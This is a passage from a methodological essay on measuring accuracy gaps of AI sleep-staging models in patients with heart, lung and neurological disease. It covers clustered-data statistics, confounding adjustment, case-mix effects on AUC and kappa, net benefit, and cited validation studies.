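Here m is the number of epochs per patient and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two epochs from the same patient. Even a small ρ can have a large effect when m is large. If average accuracy is 82%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between patients, ρ is about 0.042. With 1,000 epochs per patient, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.042, or about 43, so the 35,000 epochs hold as much information as roughly 800 independent ones.

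If the researcher ignored this, the 95% interval for the 2-point gap would run from 1.6 to 2.4 instead of from −0.7 to 4.7, and an inconclusive result would look like overwhelming evidence of a gap. The mistake could also benefit the developer, because with the narrower interval the model would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses formulas, such as a standard test for the difference between two proportions, that treat every example as independent. That is reasonable with one X-ray per patient, but not with sleep epochs, because each patient contributes many. The simplest remedy is to calculate one accuracy per patient and compare those values between groups. Another is the bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data, provided each resample draws whole patients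 rather than single epochs. With either method, several nights from one patient should be grouped together.

### Testing many groups

Testing more disease groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If a researcher tests four groups at the 5% level and the model is equally accurate in all of them, the chance of at least one significant gap is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, assuming independent tests. With 20 groups, it is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For four groups, this raises the number of patients needed to detect a 2-point gap from about 250 to about 360 per group.

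The correction reduces false alarms, but its stricter threshold also makes a real gap easier to miss, which is the main worry when a developer wants to show that a model is safe. To claim that the model is non-inferior in all four groups, the developer doesn't need the correction, because all four tests have to succeed. But if the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, all four will succeed only about 41% of the time.

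Rankings of groups are even less stable than single gaps. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for patients who would get different predictions from different models. It ranked subgroups by how strongly the models disagreed, but the rankings from two parts of the data had a correlation of only 0.032, which is close to random. Disagreement also depended on how many models were compared. One pair of models disagreed noticeably in 5.7% of subgroups, but among five models, at least one pair did so in 42.4%.

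*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) is more encouraging. Its subgroup estimates correlated strongly between different parts of the data, although the results depended on the smallest subgroup size the method allowed. The size of a gap in a large group probably repeats fairly well, but the ranking of many small groups with similar gaps probably does not. So a finding that the model does worst in neurological disease is weaker than it sounds, unless the neurological group is large or its gap is much larger than the others.

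### Adjusting for age, apnea and hospital

Patients with a disease differ from other patients in other ways, most obviously age. In this invented example, 80% of the disease group and 20% of the comparison group are 65 or over.

| Age | Accuracy without the disease | Accuracy with the disease | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 86% | 84% | 2 points |
| 65 and over | 78% | 76% | 2 points |
| All ages | 84.4% | 77.6% | 6.8 points |

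At any age, the gap is 2 points. The other 4.8 points arise because the model does worse in older people and the disease group is older. To adjust for age, the researcher can reweight the comparison group so that 80% of it is also 65 or over. Its accuracy becomes 79.6%, and the gap shrinks to 2 points. A regression can adjust for several characteristics at once in much the same way.

Each adjustment changes what the accuracy gap measures. After adjusting for age, the gap measures how much less accurate the model is in patients with the disease than in people of the same age without it. This helps to find the cause of the gap, but it is a misleading description of the accuracy these patients can expect.

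Adjusting for the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI) is trickier because heart failure can itself cause pauses in breathing. If apnea merely happens to be more common in the disease group, adjusting removes an unrelated cause of error. But if heart failure causes the pauses that make the model fail, adjusting removes part of the loss of accuracy that the researcher set out to measure. The adjusted gap then shows only whether heart failure lowers accuracy in some other way.

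Adjusting for the hospital separates the effect of the disease from the effects of local equipment and scoring habits, but only if each hospital contributed patients both with and without the disease. In the stroke study by Bose and colleagues, the stroke patients and the typical sleepers came from different places, so no regression could separate the effect of stroke from the effect of location. Strøm and colleagues used a better design, comparing patients with other people at the same research centres, but the difference in kappa was not significant, which again leaves open how large the gap might be.

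Most regressions also assume that the characteristics act separately, so that a disease lowers accuracy by the same number of points at every age. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* gives reason to doubt this, because most of the subgroups it found combined at least three characteristics, such as age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

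### A regression on 6,633 sleep recordings

Dei Rossi and colleagues carried out one of the larger adjusted analyses in sleep staging. They tested their models on 6,633 recordings from the university hospital in Bern, which had supplied no training data. They then related each recording's score to the patient's age, sex, AHI and periodic limb movement index (the number of repetitive leg movements per hour).

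The researchers used generalized additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS). Ordinary regression estimates the expected score for each kind of patient and assumes that the spread around it is the same for all of them. GAMLSS estimates the spread too, so it can show that an AI model's scores vary more in some patients even if the average score is no lower. It can also fit curves, which the researchers did for age. Because F1 scores lie between 0 and 1, they used a distribution confined to that range, and allowed for scores of exactly 0 or 1.

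The table gives the estimated effects on the expected score of the combined model. "None" means that the researchers' selection procedure dropped the variable.

| Score | Male sex | AHI | Limb movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| F1, wake | −0.24 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| F1, N1 | none | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| F1, N2 | none | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| F1, N3 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
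| F1, REM | none | −0.05 | none |

These numbers are on a log-odds scale, not in points. For a 50-year-old woman with no apneas or limb movements, the regression gives 1.12 for macro-F1, which converts to a score of 1 / (1 + e^−1.12), or 0.754. For a man who is otherwise the same, it gives 1.12 − 0.06 = 1.06, which converts to 0.743. So the adjusted difference between the sexes is about 1.1 points for macro-F1, 2.9 for wake and 2.8 for N3.

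The AHI effect is more believable if it refers to ten events per hour, in which case an AHI of 30 would lower macro-F1 by about 3 points. It cannot refer to a single event per hour, because the same AHI would then cut macro-F1 from 0.75 to 0.41. That drop is far too large for a data set with an average AHI of 17.7 and an average macro-F1 of about 0.72. With either unit, the effect sizes in the AHI and limb-movement columns are not directly comparable with those for sex.

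Age has no single coefficient, because its effect is a curve. Macro-F1 was lower in both children and old people than in between.

Adjustment mattered in this sample because men were on average 4.1 years older than women and had 8.6 more breathing events and 5.0 more limb movements per hour. According to Dei Rossi and colleagues, these differences largely explained the apparent gap between the sexes in N3 and REM. After adjustment, the gap disappeared in REM but not in N3.

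The regression had no variable for heart, lung or neurological disease, and the researchers suspect that such comorbidities cause some of the decline in accuracy among older patients. If they are right, adjusting for age can hide part of a disease's effect. Older people in the comparison group may have the same disease without a diagnosis code, and the model will then do badly in them too.

### Scores that change while the model doesn't

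If two groups have different mixes of stages, the model's overall accuracy can differ between them even if it recognises each stage equally well in both. Here is another invented example.

| Stage | Recall in both groups | Share of night, comparison group | Share of night, disease group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| N1 | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| N2 | 85% | 50% | 40% |
| N3 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
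| REM | 88% | 20% | 10% |

The model's accuracy is 83.1% in the comparison group and 79.8% in the disease group. The 3.3-point gap arises because patients in the disease group spend more of the night in N1 sleep, which the model classifies poorly in both groups.

Kappa can move in the opposite direction, making a model look much better in someone who sleeps badly than in a good sleeper. Suppose a model only separates wake from sleep and gets 90% of each right, so its accuracy is 90% in any patient. In someone awake for half the recording, kappa is 0.80. In a good sleeper who is awake for a tenth of it, chance agreement rises to about 0.76 and kappa falls to 0.59.

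*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) works out which performance measures should stay the same when the mix of patients changes, for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. The answer depends on whether the model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. A prognosis usually predicts a later effect, such as a heart attack, from causes such as age and cholesterol. If a hospital has older patients but a given risk profile carries the same risk there, the predicted risks stay correct (the model remains calibrated), but the AUC changes. A diagnosis usually predicts a disease from the symptoms it causes. If the disease is more common but causes the same symptoms, the AUC stays the same and the calibration changes.

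Even a prognostic model that gives every patient their true risk can have a lower AUC in a disease group than in a comparison group, because patients with similar risks are harder to tell apart. Suppose half the patients in the comparison group have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. The model's AUC is 0.74. If half the patients in the disease group have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk, its AUC in that group is 0.60.

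Van Amsterdam checked the theory against published tests of 342 cardiovascular models and found that AUC varied more in prognostic models than in diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. Only 11 of the models were diagnostic, so this is weak support. The theory also implies that if neither calibration nor AUC changes between two settings, the settings probably didn't differ in any way that mattered, so the result isn't a sign of robustness.

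Sleep staging resembles diagnosis because the sleep stage produces the signals. If two groups differ only in how much of each stage they have, recall for each stage should be the same, so a drop in recall suggests another problem. In practice, a difference in stage mix can be hard to separate from other problems. For example, the short nights in the study by Chen and colleagues lowered agreement in REM sleep itself. Many models also use neighbouring epochs to decide on a stage, so frequent switching between stages can lower recall.

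Scores also differ in whether the figure for all patients is a weighted average of the figures for each group. Accuracy in all patients is such an average, with each group weighted by its size, and the formula with 1 − p relies on this. Statisticians call measures with this property collapsible. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026), which is about comparing treatments, gives the difference between two risks as an example.

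AUC isn't collapsible in this sense. In each of the comparison group's 10% and 50% halves, everyone has the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, but it is 0.74 for the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p therefore won't correct an AUC gap measured against everyone. Kappa and F1 don't average this simply either.

### An AUC that compares patients across groups

An AUC calculated within a disease group also doesn't show whether a model overestimates risk for the whole group. If a model overestimates every COPD patient's risk by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, so the AUC within the group doesn't change. But a hospital that uses one threshold for everybody will treat too many COPD patients.

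In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a group-level AUC to detect this. An ordinary AUC for a group compares pairs of its members, one who had the event and one who didn't. The group-level AUC also includes pairs in which only one person belongs to the group. They define a group-level concordance index in the same way. It measures how often the person who had the event earlier had the higher predicted risk.

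They tested both measures on PREVENT, an equation that predicts heart attacks and strokes caused by clogged arteries, using the records of 166,088 Americans. The AUC within each racial group was nearly the same, at 0.785 for Asian patients, 0.773 for White patients and 0.772 for Black patients. The group-level AUC was 0.710 for Asian patients and about 0.79 for White and Black patients, which suggests a problem that the usual within-group AUC did not show.

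However, Asian patients had the highest group-level concordance index, at 0.840, against about 0.77 for the others. The equation therefore ranks Asian patients unusually well by this measure but unusually badly by the other new one. The two measures also conflicted for publicly insured patients, whose group-level AUC was far above the within-group figure (0.825 against 0.676) while their group-level concordance was below it (0.630 against 0.683). Wang and colleagues describe the two patterns as related but not identical, which seems to understate the difference.

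Easy comparisons may again be part of the problem, such as ranking someone from a high-risk group who has a heart attack above a healthy person from a low-risk group. Wang and colleagues leave the statistical properties for later work and warn that the estimates are very uncertain for small groups, even in a large data set. That warning applies to most disease groups, because they are small.

No single score avoids all these problems. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures for models with a yes-or-no outcome and recommends reporting AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the predicted risks.

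### Is a gap evidence of a bad model?

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that gaps in accuracy between groups are often a poor guide to a model's quality. In every kind of difference between groups that they consider, even a model that makes perfect use of the information it receives can be more accurate in one group than in another. Some patients are harder to assess from that information, and unlimited training data wouldn't change that.

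Their examples concern race and ethnicity, but the same reasoning applies to disease. If REM sleep looks less distinctive in Parkinson's disease, even an ideal sleep model would make more mistakes in those patients. This gap would come from the limits of the signal, so a better model trained on the same signal couldn't remove it. Equal accuracy can also be misleading, because the model may fall far short of what is possible in a group that is easier to assess.

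They suggest a controlled evaluation alongside the ordinary one. The researcher reweights the whole test population so that it matches the disease group on a chosen variable, as in the age example, and compares the model's performance in the two. What to match on depends on how the groups differ:

- If patients with the same features have the same outcomes in both groups, and only the mix of features differs, matching on the features should remove the gap.
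- If the groups differ only in how common each outcome is, matching on the outcome should remove it, provided the model doesn't use group membership. In sleep staging, this would mean matching on sleep stage.
- If the disease changes what the signal looks like for a given outcome, neither works in general. Matching on the model's predicted risk removes the gap if the model is already the best possible for each group.

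Pfohl and colleagues confirmed most of these patterns in simulations. In US census data, matching on features explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance. Giving the model each person's group improved the insurance predictions for nearly all groups. A clinical equivalent would be giving a sleep model the patient's diagnoses.

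A controlled evaluation can also hide a flaw in the model. If a model has learned little about older people because few were in its training data, it will do badly in older people with and without the disease. Matching on age then removes the accuracy gap between patients with the disease and those without it, even though more training data from older people might have prevented that gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also show that when a group's features barely overlap with everyone else's, matching on features will appear to explain any gap. The overlap could be nearly this small for a disease that obviously alters the signal, as some heart-rhythm disorders alter an electrocardiogram.

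An unadjusted gap is also useful because it describes the accuracy patients receive. In the age example, the model is 77.6% accurate in people with the disease. A doctor who reads its report on such a patient has to take that figure into account, whether the cause is the disease, the patient's age or a signal that no model could read better. The adjusted gap of 2 points is more useful to the developer, who wants to know what to fix. Pfohl and colleagues don't dispute this, and recommend using controlled evaluations alongside ordinary ones.

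But even unadjusted accuracy isn't the same as benefit. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* proposes judging a model by the clinical benefit it brings to each group. The standard calculation of net benefit counts the cases a model finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. Suppose four false alarms cancel out one found case, and consider 1,000 patients in each group:

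- In the comparison group, 50 patients have the condition. The model finds 40 of them and raises 95 false alarms. Its accuracy is 89.5%, and its net benefit is 40 − 95/4, or about 16 cases. Treating nobody would score 0, and treating everybody would score far less.
- In the disease group, 300 patients have the condition. The model finds 240 and raises 140 false alarms. Its accuracy is 80%, and its net benefit is 240 − 140/4, or 205 cases. Treating everybody would score 300 − 700/4, or 125.

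The model is 9.5 points less accurate in the disease group than in the comparison group, but it improves on the best policy without a model by 80 cases in the disease group and by only 16 in the comparison group. Withdrawing it from the disease group because of the accuracy gap would hurt the patients it helps most.

THIS Institute also warns that attempts to make models fairer often worsen performance in the groups where the models worked well, without improving it in the groups where they worked poorly. For example, a developer could close a gap between 84% and 79% by degrading the model to 79% for everyone, which wouldn't help anyone with the disease.

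## How disease changes the signal the model reads

An accuracy gap shows that a model does worse in patients with a disease, but not why. One way to look for the reason is to trace how the disease affects the heart, breathing or brain, how that changes what the sensor records and what the model calculates from it, and which sleep stages the model then confuses.

### Heart rhythm, pacemakers and heart drugs

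Models that identify sleep stages from the heartbeat depend on the nerves that control the heart. *It is All in the Wrist* (Wulterkens, Fonseca and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical model, which uses pulse and movement data from a wristband. The software finds each beat in the pulse wave, measures the interval to the next beat, and calculates 132 features of how these intervals vary around each epoch. A neural network learns which features go with which sleep stage. As sleep deepens, the nerves that slow the heart become more active, so the heart rate drops and rises and falls more clearly with each breath, at 0.15 to 0.4 cycles per second. In REM sleep, the heart rate changes abruptly, and slower variation (0.04 to 0.15 cycles per second) increases.

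Atrial fibrillation weakens this link between heartbeat and sleep. The upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, and the beats come at irregular intervals whatever the sleep stage. A model trained on normal rhythms could mistake this irregularity for the unsteady heartbeat of REM sleep. A pacemaker that paces the heart at a fixed rate leaves almost no variation between beats. Beta-blockers have a subtler effect, blocking the signals that speed up the heart so that it beats more slowly and its surges in rate are smaller.

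The best comparison is between patients who take beta-blockers and patients who don't. In *Performance of cardiorespiratory-based sleep staging in patients using beta blockers*, Hermans, van Meulen and Anderer (2024) tested an existing model on 57 users and 57 non-users of similar age, all with sleep disorders. The model uses an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a breathing belt around the chest. When it classified sleep into four stages, kappa was 0.635 in users and 0.660 in non-users, and accuracy was 78.1% and 78.8%. Neither difference was significant, and the researchers concluded that beta-blockers don't impair the model.

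That claim is a little too strong for a study with 57 patients per group. If accuracy varied between patients as much as it did with Wulterkens and colleagues' wristband (a standard deviation of 7.3 points), the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −2.0 to 3.4 points. The study makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely but can't exclude a loss of 3 points. The groups were matched by age, so age is unlikely to explain any gap, but the patients taking the drugs probably had more heart disease, because doctors had prescribed the drugs to treat a condition. The result therefore applies to the drug and the disease together. It is also less informative about wristbands, because this model could rely on breathing when the heartbeat was uninformative.

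The evidence on atrial fibrillation is harder to interpret. In *Watch-PAT is Useful in the Diagnosis of Sleep Apnea*, Tauman, Berall and colleagues (2020) tested WatchPAT, a wrist device whose finger probe measures the pulse and the tone of small arteries. In 101 patients diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, its sleep staging was 62% accurate, with a kappa of 0.42. This can't be compared directly with the 78% in the beta-blocker study, because the device, patients and sleep centres were all different. Tauman and colleagues had no comparison group without the diagnosis, so they used an earlier study of the general population, whose accuracy they describe as very close to theirs.

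A comparison within the study is more informative, because only 46 of the 101 patients had atrial fibrillation on the night of the test. In the other 55, accuracy was 63.4% and kappa was 0.45. If all patients contributed about the same number of epochs, accuracy in the 46 must have been about 60% to give the overall figure of 62% ((55 × 63.4 + 46 × 60.3) / 101). On this estimate, accuracy was about 3 points lower in patients with active fibrillation, so most of the device's errors had some other cause. The two groups may also have differed in age or in how ill they were.

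Grouping patients by diagnosis can understate how much an abnormal rhythm affects accuracy, because more than half of this disease group didn't have the abnormal rhythm that night. If irregular beats lower accuracy by 3 points, comparing everyone who has the diagnosis with everyone who doesn't would show a gap of only about 1.4 points.

Gruwez, Ezzat and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of smartphone-based photoplethysmography for rate and rhythm monitoring*, tested a method that detects the pulse from changes in the light that the skin reflects. Most wristbands use the same method. Fifty patients awaiting a procedure for atrial fibrillation held a finger over their phone's camera for a minute, twice a day for eight weeks, and took a short ECG before and after each reading. The phone's heart rate was wrong by more than 10% in 1.4% of measurements taken during normal rhythm and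 25.3% of those taken during fibrillation.

In fibrillation, the phone's reading was on average 6.6 beats per minute too low, and the error grew at higher heart rates. A likely reason is that when one beat follows another too soon, the heart has little time to fill, so too little blood reaches the fingertip for the phone to detect the second beat. A beat missed this way would give a sleep model one long interval instead of two short ones.

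The same 50 patients provided all the measurements, so differences between people explain less of the contrast than they would in a comparison of two separate groups. But the patients' hearts also beat faster in fibrillation, averaging 95 beats per minute against 66, so the faster rate may have contributed to the errors along with the irregular rhythm. The ECGs came before and after the phone reading, not during it, so some apparent errors may be real changes in heart rate. Accuracy in a one-minute reading from a still finger is also a poor predictor of accuracy over a whole night with a wristband.

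In *Accuracy of continuous photoplethysmography-based 1 min mean heart rate assessment*, Hermans, Isaksen and colleagues (2023) had 50 patients with persistent atrial fibrillation wear a smartwatch and a portable ECG for at least 24 hours. They discarded 40% of all minutes, nearly always because the watch's signal was poor. In 93.7% of the remaining minutes, and 97% of those at night, the watch's average heart rate was within 10% of the ECG's. If the discarded minutes count as failures, the watch was within 10% in only 56% of all minutes. Even an accurate average may not be enough for sleep staging, which uses the intervals between individual beats.

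In the smartwatch study, agreement was lower in patients with heart failure. They made up 7 of the 15 patients with low agreement but only 6 of the other 35. Heart failure was the only one of 27 characteristics that differed significantly between the two groups, so the result could easily be due to chance.

The concern about pacing is based on physiology rather than measured errors, because neither pulse study included anyone with a pacemaker. *Quick Diagnosis in Obstructive Sleep Apnea Syndrome*, which tested WatchPAT in 51 patients, also excluded people with pacemakers, along with those who had arrhythmia, severe lung disease, or damaged blood vessels or nerves in the limbs.

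Developers can build models that don't use the heartbeat. In *Validation of a deep learning-based system for sleep staging*, Sousa, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) tested a model that stages sleep using only breathing belts around the chest and abdomen. In 88 patients with atrial fibrillation, it agreed with experts on whether the patient was awake in 91% of epochs, in REM sleep in 95% and in non-REM sleep in 87%.

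These figures overstate how well the model tells the stages apart, because an epoch of N2 that it mistakes for wake still counts as a correct "not REM". The model found 77% of the REM epochs and 81% of the wake epochs. Each mistake counts against exactly two of the three stages, so the overall error rate is half of 9 + 5 + 13, or 13.5%, and the accuracy is about 86%. This isn't comparable with WatchPAT's 62%, which is for four stages. This study too lacked a comparison group, and some of its authors work for the company that makes the software. But the physiological argument is reasonable, since an irregular heartbeat doesn't directly disturb the signal from a breathing belt. Sousa and colleagues warn that heart failure might disturb it, because heart failure can change breathing itself.

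### Breathing that stops, swells or slows

Sleep apnea disturbs the steady breathing that helps models recognise non-REM sleep. The airway closes, breathing stops or becomes shallow for ten seconds or more, and the sleeper often wakes briefly and gasps. A model trained on few such patients could label these stretches as wake or REM sleep. The heart also tends to slow during each pause and speed up after it.

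In Cheyne-Stokes breathing, which is most common in heart failure, the breaths grow deeper, then shallower, then stop, in a cycle that lasts about a minute. One 30-second epoch may contain mostly deep breaths and the next mostly a pause, although the patient's sleep stage hasn't changed. A model that takes several minutes of signal at once can detect the cycle if its training data included such patients. Studies of Cheyne-Stokes breathing often choose patients with few other diseases. *Interaction Between Arousals and Ventilation During Cheyne-Stokes Respiration in Heart Failure Patients* covers 22 patients and excludes anyone with COPD, but a clinic would see Cheyne-Stokes patients who also have COPD.

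The effect of COPD is hard to predict. Narrowed airways slow exhalation, and many patients use neck and chest muscles to help them breathe. Those muscles go slack in REM sleep, so breathing may become much shallower. This could cause a model to make more errors, or it could make REM sleep easier to recognise. The test of the radio-wave model is one of the few studies that have measured the accuracy of sleep staging in COPD.

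There is much more evidence on sleep apnea. In *Sleep Staging from Electrocardiography and Respiration with Deep Learning*, Sun, Ganglberger and colleagues (2019) trained models on recordings from a Boston sleep laboratory and tested them on 1,000 other recordings from the same laboratory. The models are old, but the study is still useful because it reports results from different signals in the same patients. The table gives kappa for five sleep stages.

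| AHI | Heartbeat only | Abdominal belt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 0.519 | 0.584 | 0.608 |
| 5 to below 15 | 0.499 | 0.585 | 0.604 |
| 15 to below 30 | 0.471 | 0.563 | 0.600 |
| 30 and over | 0.427 | 0.533 | 0.574 |

From the mildest to the most severe category of apnea, kappa fell by 0.092 with the heartbeat alone, 0.051 with the breathing belt alone and 0.034 with both. The heartbeat-only model may have lost the most because the swings in heart rate around each pause in breathing hide the smaller changes that distinguish the sleep stages. Patients with severe apnea also tend to be older, and the heartbeat-only model did much worse in people aged 60 and over (kappa 0.426) than in those under 40 (0.54). The table doesn't separate the effect of apnea from that of age.

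The last two values in the "Both" column may be wrong. Sun and colleagues report kappa for three ways of grouping the sleep stages, and in all three the values for moderate and severe apnea are identical to those for moderate and severe limb movements. Someone probably copied one set over the other. If the apnea values are wrong, combining the two signals may preserve accuracy in patients with apnea less well than the table suggests.

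Medication made little difference. With both signals, kappa was 0.600 for everyone, 0.595 for people on blood-pressure drugs, and ranged across medication groups from 0.588 for people taking antidepressants or neuroleptics to 0.627 for those taking Z-drugs, a type of sleeping pill. Even the heartbeat-only model scored about the same in people on blood-pressure drugs (0.495) as in everyone (0.494), which supports the beta-blocker study and extends it to a model with no breathing signal. But the support is weak, because some blood-pressure drugs don't act on the heart, and the comparison is with all patients, 38% of whom were on blood-pressure drugs.

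The confidence intervals in this study are too narrow. For the model with both signals, the 95% interval for kappa is 0.599 to 0.602. Sun and colleagues attribute this narrowness to the 660,000 epochs in the test, and on this basis they call every difference between groups significant. But the epochs came from only 1,000 recordings, whose individual kappas ranged from about −0.1 to 0.9. With a standard deviation of 0.12 between recordings, as in the wristband study, the interval would be about 0.593 to 0.607, or about five times as wide. The difference between men (0.594) and women (0.602) could then easily be chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the heartbeat-only model's drop of 0.092 in severe apnea.

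### When bad signal is thrown away

Sun and colleagues' software flagged about 25% of the heartbeat segments and about 10% of the breathing segments as faulty signal (artifact), and removed them from the first stage of training. The researchers also excluded 962 of 9,644 recordings because they had fewer than 100 clean epochs. The test used about 660 epochs per recording, well short of a full night, so the flagged segments probably didn't count towards the scores either.

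A filter like this can remove the patients in whom the model is most likely to fail. One of its rules looked for false heartbeats by detecting sudden changes in the interval between beats, but real beats also produce such changes in atrial fibrillation. Sun and colleagues kept patients with atrial fibrillation in the data so that the model would learn from them, but the filter may have discarded much of their signal. Filtering could also discard breathing-belt signals from patients with severe lung disease, if laboured breathing or coughing makes the signals look faulty.

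Suppose the filter discards 10% of the night in patients without a disease and 40% in patients with it, and the model is 80% accurate on the rest in both groups. The accuracy gap is zero, but the model has correctly labelled 72% of the night in patients without the disease and only 48% in patients with it. That difference matters to a doctor who wants to know how long a patient slept.

Recruitment rules can also exclude the patients with the most abnormal signals before anyone records them. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested a smartwatch in *Validity and clinical utility of a wrist-worn device against polysomnography*. They excluded people who slept less than four hours, although insomnia was one of the conditions they wanted to study. They also excluded people whose stroke or dementia would have affected their understanding of the consent form. This second rule is ethically reasonable,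 but it leaves out many of the patients with the most abnormal brain waves.

### Worse nights, lower scores

Disease can also lower a model's accuracy by changing the mix of sleep stages. *Retrospective cross-validation of automated sleep staging using electroocular recording* (Levendowski, Popovic and colleagues, 2012) compared human and automatic staging in 19 apparently healthy people and 68 with suspected breathing disorders. Both methods found less N3 and REM sleep, and more wake and N1, as the disorder became more severe. The extra N1 alone would tend to lower accuracy.

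The smartwatch study gives a rough idea of how much the mix matters. The watch was 89.9% accurate at telling sleep from wake in people without a sleep disorder, 85.5% in those with sleep apnea and 83.0% in those with insomnia. It recognised sleep well but missed more than half of all wake epochs:

| Group | Sleep epochs recognised | Wake epochs recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sleep disorder | 97.4% | 45.7% | 89.9% |
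| Sleep apnea | 92.5% | 49.0% | 85.5% |
| Insomnia | 94.2% | 37.6% | 83.0% |

A device like this loses accuracy when a patient lies awake. The averages imply that people without a sleep disorder were awake for about 14% of the recording and people with insomnia for about 20%. If the watch had recognised sleep and wake as well in insomnia as in the comparison group (97.4% and 45.7%), its accuracy with 20% wake would have been 97.4 − 0.20 × (97.4 − 45.7), or about 87%. So just under 3 of the 7 points lost in insomnia came from the extra time awake, and about 4 came from poorer recognition. This estimate is approximate because it treats group averages as if they described a single patient. Guo and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in how well the watch recognised individual sleep stages, but the groups had only 30 to 47 people.

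The watch detected wake slightly better in patients with apnea than in the comparison group, but it detected sleep less well. Perhaps it classified the gasps and movements that end each pause in breathing as wake. For the wristband in Wulterkens and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.60 in patients with disordered breathing and 0.63 in the other patients, and accuracy didn't differ significantly.

Frequent stage changes cause a separate problem, because models that use neighbouring epochs tend to smooth over short interruptions. Wulterkens and colleagues noticed that their model often missed brief spells of non-REM sleep within a REM period. The research recordings of Strøm and colleagues show the same effect with brain waves, as human scorers found an average of 146 stage changes per night and the original model found 108.

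### Slow brain waves and missing spindles

Neurological disease can alter the waves that define the sleep stages. In Parkinson's disease, the brain's rhythm often slows during wakefulness. Scorers and models both treat a slower rhythm as a sign of drowsiness, so they may score an awake patient as N1. Sleep spindles, one of the main signs of N2, may be weak or absent. Rapid eye movements may be sparse in REM sleep, and in REM sleep behaviour disorder the chin muscle may stay tense, so REM sleep can resemble wake. Strøm and colleagues cite an older model whose kappa was 0.73 in elderly people without the disorder but 0.54 in patients with it. The model detected less than half of those patients' REM sleep.

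A stroke can damage one side of the brain and leave slow waves over the injured area even when the patient is awake. The largest loss of accuracy in any of these tests is the fall of 32.7 points, from 87.8% to 55.1%, when Bose and colleagues moved their model from typical US sleepers to stroke patients in Bangalore. It divides into two parts:

- Training on stroke patients instead raised accuracy to 74.7%, which recovered 19.6 points.
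- The other 13.1 points remained.

The 19.6 points include whatever the model gained by adapting to the hospital's equipment and scorers, so they don't measure the effect of stroke alone. The 13.1 points don't either, because some of them may reflect noisier recordings or less consistent reference labels. Sleep apnea may also have contributed, since 61% of the stroke patients had moderate or severe apnea, whereas the researchers had selected the US group for typical sleep. And the model had only about 90 stroke patients to learn from in each round of training, which may have been too few. The same design reached 87.5% on a data set of just 20 healthy young adults, but young adults sleep in similar ways, so a model probably needs fewer of them than it needs stroke patients, whose injuries differ.

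To separate the effects, the researchers would need recordings from people of similar age without stroke, made and scored at the Bangalore hospital. If the US model were 70% accurate on these recordings, 17.8 points of the fall would be due to the change of hospital and population, and 14.9 points to stroke and the diseases that accompany it.

Bose and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a signal that most influence a model's decision. In a few randomly chosen patients, doctors found that the US model often responded to slow waves from the injury, or to movement and electrode noise, instead of spindles and K-complexes. This fits the explanation that stroke changes the signal. But such maps are weak evidence about the cause of an error. In one of the two examples shown, the model gave the right answer although the map highlighted an irrelevant part of the signal,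 and in the other it gave the wrong answer although the highlighted part was closer to the relevant one.

Their comparison of sleep patterns has a similar weakness. The average time a person stayed in one sleep stage perfectly separated the stroke patients from 78 healthy people in another public data set. Stroke alone would rarely separate the groups so completely, because some strokes are mild and some healthy people sleep badly. The healthy recordings came from other laboratories, which had scored them under older rules, and this could explain part of the separation.

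The Parkinson's study offers better evidence on what more training can fix, because it included a clinic whose recordings the model hadn't been trained on. Strøm and colleagues continued training their model on the 339 recordings from the Danish and German research centres. Average kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.74 at those centres and from 0.60 to 0.64 at a separate Danish clinic. The model can't have learned that clinic's equipment, so the smaller gain must come from something the sites share, such as older patients, altered brain waves or similar scoring habits. Further training on the clinic's own recordings raised the median kappa only from 0.69 to 0.70, so local equipment and habits probably weren't the main remaining problem.

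At this clinic, the model was still less accurate in patients than in people with neither disease. Median kappa was 0.75 in the comparison group, 0.65 in REM sleep behaviour disorder, and 0.59 to 0.64 in Parkinson's disease. The comparison group was younger and had less apnea, which explains some of the gap. In the research recordings, kappa fell by about 0.003 for each year of age, so a difference of 20 years would account for 0.06. At the research centres, the comparison groups were closer in age to the patients, and the gap wasn't significant. But many of the volunteers in those groups had joined because they reported acting out dreams or moving at night, and the volunteers tended to have more apnea than the patients, which would make the gap look smaller.

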